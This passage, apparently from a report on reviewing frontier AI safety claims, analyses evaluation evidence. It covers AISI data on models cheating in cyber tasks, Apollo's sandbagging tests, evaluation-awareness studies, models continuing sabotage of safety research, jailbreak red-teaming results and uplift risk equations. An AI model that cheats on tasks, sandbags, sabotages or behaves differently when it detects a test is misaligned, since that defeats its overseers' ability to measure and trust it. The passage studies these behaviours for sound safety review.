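Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's numbers because its own test had failed.

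### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how common cheating is in AISI's own cyber tasks, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. Models are supposed to hack, but each task has a defined scope and rules. AISI counted any action outside the scope or against the rules as cheating if it served as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

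An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and measured how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor misses some cheating, its counts of cheating are lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the developer's training methods have a large influence.

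The exact ranking deserves little weight. With 475 runs, chance alone could move GPT-5.4's figure by about three percentage points either way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also gives different figures from AISI's testing, 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, which reverse the two models' order.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in those results without being caught. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can count the cases that every reviewer missed.

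Asking the models what they did doesn't work well. They did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces were also incomplete. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. Reading the traces still helps. In AISI's separate tests of monitoring, monitors that could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions. A reviewer should therefore search both the reasoning and the actions. Earlier results can be checked as well, since CAISI has built an AI tool that looks for cheating in its old transcripts.

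### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Sandbagging is hard to detect because deliberate failure can look like an ordinary mistake. Apollo tests for it by giving the model a reason to fail and checking whether its score drops. In its tests of GPT-5.5, one condition included information that a high score might lead the developer to remove the tested ability through further training or block the release. The comparison condition included no such incentive.

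GPT-5.5 did not underperform when given an incentive to do so. In one test, it answered every question correctly with and without the incentive. In another, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. However, 52% of the samples with the incentive contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, versus 0% in the comparison condition. In some of the samples with the incentive, the model identified it as a test of sandbagging or deception.

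The result does show that GPT-5.5 had the ability these questions measured and did not hide it in this setting. The test can also catch sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the earlier GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

In the 48% of samples without signs of suspicion, GPT-5.5 was right more than 99% of the time, even assuming all its wrong answers fell in that group. This makes it less likely that the model answered honestly only because it had spotted the trap, but it may have been suspicious without writing it down.

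This result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would never sandbag. The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself made the model suspect an alignment test, so the result may not carry over to situations where the stakes are just as high but less obvious. The 0% also doesn't mean that the model mistook the comparison questions for real use. Apollo was looking for signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and the model could have recognised an ordinary exam without showing any.

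Apollo's follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol also found no drop in accuracy when the model had an incentive to answer wrongly. The model mentioned an alignment test in only 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo warns that this fall is ambiguous, since the model may notice tests less often or just mention them less often. In one sandbagging assessment, the model completely misread the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads a test could do badly because it is trying to do what it wrongly thinks the examiner wants.

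Besides relying on incentives, reviewers can look for evidence of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. AISI compared ten detection methods in an exercise it published in December 2025. A simpler warning sign is that a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind.

### What evaluation awareness does to different tests

Apollo's result raises a wider doubt, because models that recognise tests may behave differently in all of them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether each of 746 records of AI use came from a test (413) or real use (333). It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest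 model did best.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. They recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and reporting this beside its result. That seems right, and a reviewer could also rewrite the tests that models recognise most easily.

In its case for white-box access, Apollo Research argues that evaluators without it must assume that the model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects their results. A deceptive model that recognises every test could pass them all. Behavioural testing can still be useful, because how much awareness undermines a test depends on what the test is for.

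Once reviewers have ruled out cheating, a high score on a capability test is good evidence that the model has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. A low score is weaker evidence because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability. To do this, it must recognise the test, have some reason to fail and fail convincingly. The GPT-5 result shows that this can happen, so a developer relying on a low score should have to present evidence against sandbagging.

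In refusal tests, a model's awareness of being tested can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. It refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when its reasoning suggested the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when its reasoning suggested the user was testing its safety. When given the same request, it complied about 32 percentage points more often if its reasoning suggested an ability test rather than a safety test.

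These correlations come from one model, on requests that Zhuang and Aranguri chose because those requests provoked the most awareness. The two researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect, but their results and discussion sections contradict each other on whether refusals rose or fell. Other studies don't settle the question. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness expressed in words had little causal effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusals in Kimi K2.5. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, warn that awareness can also make a model more willing to comply, if the model concludes that its actions will have no real consequences.

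If a model can recognise a test, its refusal rate there is weak evidence of how often it will refuse in real use. A successful attack in the same test is still useful, because it proves that the model can be made to answer. Filters outside the model are less affected, since they can block an answer whether or not the model detected the test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts results most when the test is of the model's own intentions, because a deceptive model would try to behave well during the test. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, the o3 model took covert actions in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate rose to 24.2%, so the ordinary test had detected the problem but understated it by almost half. Adding such remarks to other cases lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

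A model may still recognize a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. When they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between test-like tasks and others. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. The researchers trained this habit in deliberately, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about ordinary models, but a reasoning trace with no detectable mention of testing doesn't prove that a model behaves the same way outside a test.

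Tests of intentions can still distinguish between models. AISI placed models in the middle of tasks where sabotage of safety research had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The 7% is good reason for concern about Mythos Preview, but the zero is harder to interpret because Opus 4.7 may have behaved well or may have recognised the test.

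For claims about misuse by people, the effect of test recognition on capability tests matters most when the developer says the model lacks an ability, and its effect on refusal tests matters most when the developer relies on the model's own refusals. Tests of intentions matter less, since a person who misuses a model supplies the harmful aim. They become more relevant if the developer's argument assumes that the model will behave after release as it did in testing, as the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues does. A developer that makes this assumption should report how often the model appeared to recognise the supporting tests as tests, and whether anyone looked for recognition that the model didn't state.

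## Probing where the model's misuse limits hold and fail

When a safety claim depends on safeguards, a reviewer can find where the misuse limit lies by sending a well-chosen range of ordinary requests. The reviewer also needs people to try to defeat the safeguards, to test how well the limit holds.

### Mapping the limit

Test requests fall into three groups. Some are clearly harmful, such as asking for help breaking into a hospital's network. Others are clearly legitimate. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic's list of legitimate cybersecurity uses includes secure coding, debugging, patching, incident response, security training and taking malware apart to study it. The rest are dual-use requests, which either a defender or an attacker might send, such as asking whether a software flaw can be exploited.

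Clear cases are quick to test and can expose gross failures. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that systems have answered some malicious requests without anyone having to bypass the safeguards. Most test requests should still be dual-use, because that is where small differences between requests matter most.

Reviewers can write dual-use requests in families that cover the same subject and differ in one respect, such as how much detail the user wants or whether the target is a practice system or a live one. Each family ranges from a mild request that everyone would answer to a dangerous one that nobody would. The reviewer records where the system starts to refuse and compares that with the limit set in the policy. If the system refuses a mild request but answers a more dangerous one from the same family, the filter is probably reacting to vocabulary instead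 of danger.

Policy experts should settle the expected answer to each request before anyone runs the test. At least two people who know both the subject and the developer's policy should label the requests independently, without seeing the model's responses, because experts who have seen a refusal may find reasons to call it correct. If the labelers disagree about 30 of 200 dual-use requests, the policy is unclear, and the reviewer should ask the developer for a ruling on those 30 or report them separately. The labels have to depend on the request and what the developer knows about the user, because nobody can see the user's purpose. If the developer gives some users wider access, each access tier needs its own set of labels.

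Some responses fall between full help and refusal. Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Other systems explain the general idea and leave out the details. The experts should therefore decide beforehand how much help is acceptable, and graders should score what the answer contains instead of looking for an apology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. This reduced the direct risk, but SecureBio warns that the help could still apply to harmful inputs.

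### Missed harm and wrongful refusal

The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests that the system serves, and the wrongful-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses.

Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, and the experts have decided that the system should refuse 200 and serve 800. Four imaginary systems might do as follows:

| System | Harmful requests served | Missed-harm rate | Legitimate requests refused | Wrongful-refusal rate | Correct overall |
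|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 800 of 800 | 100% | 20% |
| Serves everything | 200 of 200 | 100% | 0 of 800 | 0% | 80% |
| Cautious filter | 4 of 200 | 2% | 120 of 800 | 15% | 87.6% |
| Permissive filter | 30 of 200 | 15% | 16 of 800 | 2% | 95.4% |

A developer that reported only missed harm could get a perfect result by refusing everything. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The system with no safeguards scores 80% because most of the requests are legitimate, and the permissive filter scores higher than the cautious one even though it answers more than seven times as many harmful requests. Which filter is better depends on the harm. If a single answer could help someone cause mass casualties, even the cautious filter's four misses may be too many. For minor fraud, its 120 wrongful refusals might be the bigger problem.

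Harmful requests are likely to be much rarer in real use than in a test. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, it will block about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one it could catch. A test full of dual-use requests can't show how often the filter wrongly blocks requests in real use, because most users never ask for anything close to what is prohibited. The reviewer should also measure wrongful refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic.

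Developers knowingly accept some wrongful refusals. Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless and low-risk requests that fall close to prohibited ones. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic expected Fable 5's biology filters to block many legitimate users, but used them anyway because misuse could be catastrophic. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

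A reviewer should still count these deliberate blocks as wrongful refusals. Otherwise a developer could widen the margin, and the additional legitimate requests it blocked would go uncounted.

### Comparing the test methods

Reviewers have four main ways to look for failures, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Both error rates, and whether a new version is better or worse than the last | What happens when a refused user tries something else |
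| Automated testing, in which software generates and varies the attacks | How often safeguards fail over many attempts, and in which areas | Attacks that the software is not able to devise |
| Expert red team | Whether skilled people who adapt can get through, and how long they need | How often the system fails in ordinary use |
| Public bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws | Flaws that a small team would not think of, including after release | How hard people looked, if nobody reports anything |

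The results for Fable 5 depended heavily on the test method. SC Media reports that the model's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. When Anthropic used automated attacks that ran for 400 turns, 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The automated result is also limited, because Anthropic describes most of the tasks as simple and unlike real cyber use. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

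Fixed test sets can include known attacks as well as plain requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are useful for comparing versions, but they don't mean that 91.5% of attackers will fail. A conversation of several turns is a harder test than a single message, so reviewers should report fixed and multi-turn results separately, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does.

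Bounties need clear rules for what counts as a success. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later said it would open a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws (Quartz, 2026). The programme's rules should specify who judges submissions. If the developer alone decides, a reviewer should look at a sample of rejected reports.

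It makes sense to start with the cheaper methods. A developer can run a fixed test set on every new version and use automated attacks to find weak areas, so experts don't spend their limited hours on flaws software could have found. A bounty is most useful after release, when many more people can try the system.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a system refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if the failure rate were higher. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper bound. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a reviewer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

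This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the requests are a random sample of the ones the claim covers. Tests often break both assumptions. If a team writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each one ten times, the system may treat all ten versions alike. The team then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%. A developer that reports a refusal rate of 100% should say how many different requests it used.

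A failure rate of 1% may still be too high, because someone who sent 300 harmful requests would probably get at least one answered.

The larger problem is that a determined attacker looks for a weak spot and then uses it repeatedly, rather than choosing requests at random. A system could refuse 99.99% of harmful requests as most people would word them and still have a universal jailbreak that works nearly every time. The 300 clean trials provide almost no evidence about whether such a jailbreak exists.

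When testing against an adversary who adapts, the reviewer should report how many people searched for flaws, how long they spent, what they knew and what they found. An unsuccessful search doesn't by itself give a failure rate. If a red team finds nothing in 100 hours, a flaw might still take 110 hours to find, or 10,000.

### Matching the red team to the attacker

If a red team fails to break the safeguards, the result supports a claim only about attackers who are no stronger than the team. For example, OpenAI thinks that if the team tried only simple prompting, the result may support only a claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

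Finding a flaw can take much more skill than using it, and a novice can copy a method that an expert has published. To test a claim about novices with three months and less than $30,000, the reviewer should therefore have experts, rather than novices, look for flaws, and then check in a controlled setting whether novices could use what the experts found.

The attacker's time is harder to match. An attacker who works ten hours a week for three months has about 130 hours, which is more than one tester can spend in a review that lasts a week or two. Adding people helps, but ten people with 13 hours each may all get stuck at the same point. If the team has much less time than the attacker described in the claim, the report should give both figures.

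The team also needs a budget for whatever the attacker could buy, such as extra accounts, computing power and other people's help. If the developer exempts the red team from account bans to speed up testing, the test doesn't measure how well the bans work, so someone else should test them.

Giving the team inside information can partly make up for a short review. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A team with this help will probably find flaws sooner than an outsider would, so the time it takes will understate how long the safeguards might hold against outsiders. That is acceptable because the aim is to find flaws before release, and some inside details may leak later. The team's report should state what inside information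 it had.

How red-teamers are paid affects how hard they look for flaws. Those who earn a flat fee have little reason to continue after their first success or to try an approach that may lead nowhere. A bonus for each distinct flaw, larger for serious ones, would give them a reason to keep looking. Paying for each harmful answer would be a mistake, because red-teamers could collect repeatedly for the same flaw.

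### Testing each safeguard and the whole system

The safety claim is about the whole system, so the red team should attack the system as users will get it. Separate tests of the refusal training and the filters can't replace this, because an attack that defeats one may be more likely to defeat the other. Suppose the model answers 10% of attacks when the filters are off, and the filters alone miss 5%. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.5% of attacks will get past both, but if the model answers every attack that the filters miss, 5% will.

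Testing only the whole system can hide a broken safeguard behind one that works. SecureBio found such a case in GPT-6.2 Astra. It received access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release, and tested versions of the same model with different safeguard configurations. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biology filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them without the filters. With production safeguards on, the system blocked every request.

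Reviewers who tested only the production system would have missed this weakness, while testing only with the filters off would have made the product look almost unprotected. SecureBio thinks the model's own refusals still matter because attackers might get past the filters and developers may switch them off for trusted users.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the test run with the biology filters off. This is good evidence that outside testing before release can lead to a quick fix. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would resist attackers, because the test used a set of tasks and did not measure how long an expert would need to get past the production safeguards.

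### What recent tests found

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to break. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. On the earlier model, the expert could use a publicly known flaw, and the attack worked 98% of the time. The later model required a new and complex attack, which worked 89% of the time.

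These figures come from two chosen models, so they aren't an average for the industry. AISI also found large differences elsewhere:

- Two recent models from different companies needed very different amounts of expert time for the same category of request. One took 30 minutes and the other about ten times as long.
- On a single model, a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological misuse.
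- An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

Reviewers can infer little about a model's cyber safeguards from a strong result in biology. AISI suggests that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, which would make cybersecurity harder because it has many. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its safeguards matters most.

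AISI's experts also broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Their universal jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result covers only queries OpenAI chose. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI added filters that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and improved its defences against universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found. These are sensible responses, but listing them doesn't show how well they work. The most useful follow-up would be for AISI's team to attack the new system with the same queries and report how long it took.

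Counting jailbreaks without judging their severity can mislead in either direction. AISI points out that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for cyber jailbreaks. The proposed scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Quartz lists its four measures:

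- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do;
- breadth, or how many kinds of task it helps with;
- ease of weaponisation, or how easily someone could put it to harmful use;
- discoverability, or how easily others could find it.

Anthropic's red-teaming of Fable 5 took more than 1,000 hours and produced a handful of successful jailbreaks, according to SC Media. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That does not rule out less severe ones, so reviewers should ask how many were found at each severity level and how many hours were spent looking. Reviewers should also measure both refusals of harmless requests and undesirable answers to harmful ones. In Anthropic's tests of more general misuse, Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but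 it gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that its latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also a single model with different safeguards. Anyone who got past all of Fable's extra safeguards would therefore have Mythos's abilities. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes system card results that give some idea of what this would mean in biology. In two research exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A bypass might save a skilled team a lot of time without giving it a workable plan. Because the model behind the safeguards has changed, the red-team results for Fable 5 and 5.1 can't establish how well Fable 5.2 resists attack.

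OpenAI's recent models show why old test results may not apply to new versions. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that jailbreak resistance had worsened by November in its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the decline. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. SecureBio's finding in biology is further evidence that refusals can weaken from one version to the next. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, so a reviewer should want a new expert attack on the whole system for each of them.

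### Disclosure, repair and retesting

A red team that finds a serious flaw should first report it privately to the developer, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. If the team published the method immediately, people with no skill could use it before the developer had time to respond. The team and the developer should agree beforehand on a deadline for the repair and on what the team may publish afterwards, so that the finding doesn't stay secret permanently. The team can tell the public how long the attack took, what it covered, how severe it was and whether the repair worked, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

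After the repair, the team should repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and rerun the legitimate requests to see whether the repair has increased wrongful refusals.

Fable 5 needed such a repair soon after its release on 9 June 2026. A reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic built a new filter before the model returned. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests, so Anthropic reduced one kind of missed harm but increased wrongful refusals.

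The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how the system would do against others. Finding the flaw had taken more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming. Developers repairing a flaw know which attack they have to stop, so they may block that attack without fixing the underlying weakness. The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement from 2.1% to 100%, because SecureBio measured it with the test that had revealed the problem. New tasks of the same kind would show whether the repair worked beyond that test.

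Reviewers can get a rough estimate of how many flaws remain by comparing the findings of two red teams that worked separately. Suppose the first team finds six flaws, the second finds five, and only one flaw appears on both lists. The first team found one-fifth of the second team's flaws, so it may have found about one-fifth of all the flaws, which would put the total at around 30. If the lists shared four flaws, the estimated total would be seven or eight. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. Little overlap is a strong reason to keep testing after the developer has repaired every flaw either team found.

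The developer should bring in a new team that hasn't worked on the earlier flaws to judge whether the system as a whole has become stronger. If the first team needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and an equally skilled team with the same information fails to find one in 70 hours, the safeguards have probably improved. If the second team succeeds in six hours by another route, the repair has fixed one flaw but left the system about as easy to break as before.

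## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

Suppose a red team needs seven hours to get past a model's safeguards. That much work would probably stop someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly slow a person who plans to spend six months on an attack. To judge a safeguard claim, a reviewer has to use the red team's hours to estimate how much harm people could still do.

Clymer and colleagues estimate the remaining risk with an "uplift model", a short set of equations that estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds in a year. They think reviewers need the model only in less obvious cases. If getting past the safeguards plainly takes more time than the assistant's answers would save, experts can reach a verdict without it.

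### How delay reduces risk

The equations treat safeguards as a source of delay. People who attempt something difficult eventually give up, some after weeks and others after a year. If safeguards make each stage take longer, more people will give up before they succeed.

The calculation compares three situations: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and the same assistant with safeguards ("post").

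| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year, where an attempt means a novice spending more than two weeks on it | Threat-model experts |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Threat-model experts |
| T | Time a person puts into an attempt, which varies from person to person (not the risk threshold T in the safety case) | Threat-model experts |
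| f_T(t) | Probability density of T: how common attempts of length t are | Threat-model experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat-model experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
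| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | The red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | The equations |

The first step is to estimate the risk if the developer never deployed the assistant:

> R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral gives the average chance of success per attempt, weighting each length of attempt by how common it is. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year. The same formula with p_pre gives the risk from the unprotected assistant.

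The next equation adds the delay:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer. For example, someone who makes three requests a day needs 30 days for 90 requests. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, that person has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

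Putting p_post into the integral gives R(post), the risk with safeguards. The risk that the assistant adds is the difference:

> U = R(post) − R(none)

The developer compares U with its risk threshold. The published equation for R(none) contains p_pre where, according to the definitions, it should contain p_none. The version above corrects this. With the published equation, a safeguarded assistant would never appear to add risk, because safeguards can only lower the chance of success compared with the unprotected assistant.

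### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people make ten attempts a year, and each success counts as one unit of damage. The safeguards triple the time everything takes, so someone using the safeguarded assistant for six months achieves as much as they would in two months with the unprotected one.

| When people give up | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with safeguards |
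|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 60% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.67% |
| After 6 months | 30% | 1.6% | 8% | 2% |
| After 12 months | 10% | 2.8% | 14% | 5% |
| Average | | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

Without the assistant, ten attempts produce 0.1 expected successes a year. An assistant without safeguards raises this to 0.5, an increase of 0.4. With safeguards, the total is 0.15, so the assistant adds 0.05, or about one extra success every 20 years. If the developer's threshold is 0.1 added successes a year, the assistant with safeguards falls below it.

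If the average success rate with safeguards were 3% instead of 1.5%, the assistant would add 0.2 successes a year, twice the threshold, and the verdict would reverse. With the curves in this example, the rate would be 3% if the safeguards lengthened the work by about two-thirds instead of tripling it.

The verdict changes at a success rate of 2%, only half a percentage point above the original estimate. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, with 153 participants, couldn't measure success rates nearly that precisely. A reviewer should therefore ask for the final estimate and the value at which each important input would change the verdict.

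### Measuring the delay

Each red-teamer produces a curve that shows how many requests they got answered within a given time. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant), then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

Developers already collect some of this data. In the red-teaming described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants reported how long they spent developing each attack. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of eight questions. This cut-off is convenient for ranking attacks but less suitable for estimating risk, because an attack that falls just short of it could still produce several answers that help someone. A reviewer would also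 want to check the self-reported hours against the access logs.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately. If the developer banned accounts during the main test, red-teamers would spend much of their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks, and luck would affect the results more. So in the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open and tells red-teamers when it would have banned them. It also adds a time penalty to their score each time, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

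A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. It can't use illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts estimate how much time those would save. Clymer and colleagues think the developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing studies.

The ban penalty can make up most of the measured delay. Suppose a red-teamer spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak, would have been banned five times, and would need 20 hours to replace each account. The total delay is 140 hours, but it falls to 45 if a stolen account takes only one hour to obtain. Adding the penalties also assumes that attackers replace accounts one at a time, when they could open several before they start. The developer should therefore report the delay with and without the ban penalty.

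The developer can also test separately how quickly it patches jailbreaks. If the red team rarely finds one, the developer has few chances to see how well its patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak the team finds and giving them to different red-teamers. This gives a less noisy estimate of how long a jailbreak stays useful.

### Testing the six assumptions

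Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equations. They acknowledge that some are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work | The assistant does the slow parts in an afternoon |
| 2. The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | More people try once success looks easier |
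| 3. Attempts are independent | Attackers share a jailbreak or copy a method that worked |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires | It also lets each attacker do more damage |
| 5. People make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly | They skip the blocked requests and get those answers elsewhere |
| 6. People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They collect months of answers while a jailbreak works |

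The second and fourth assumptions are the hardest to defend for cybersecurity. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They point out that more people might try if success became more likely, although their calculation leaves out this link too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to several types of cyberattack and expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year. Evidence from real misuse also suggests that time isn't the only factor. Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that attackers using AI can work faster and against more targets, with fewer resources.

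In the illustrative example, suppose the assistant's release encourages more people to try, so that attempts rise from 10 a year to 15. With a 1.5% success rate, the expected number of successes is 0.225. Without the assistant it would have been 0.1, so the assistant adds 0.125, which exceeds the threshold. But if the developer enters 15 attempts in the published equations, the result is only 0.075, which is below the threshold. The equations use the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so they incorrectly count the five extra attempts as if they would have happened anyway.

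The published equations would give the right answer only if the developer entered 25 attempts, far more than it expects. It could call this assumption conservative, but few people would guess that they needed so high a number. Using separate values of a and D for each situation would be simpler and easier to check.

The third assumption doesn't affect the expected number of successes, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are linked. Links between attempts do change how successes cluster. An average of 0.05 successes a year could mean one success every 20 years, or ten in the same year every 200 years. Ten at once could overwhelm the people responding and do more than ten times the damage of one. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when rare outcomes are extremely damaging, and they recommend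 modelling those outcomes separately.

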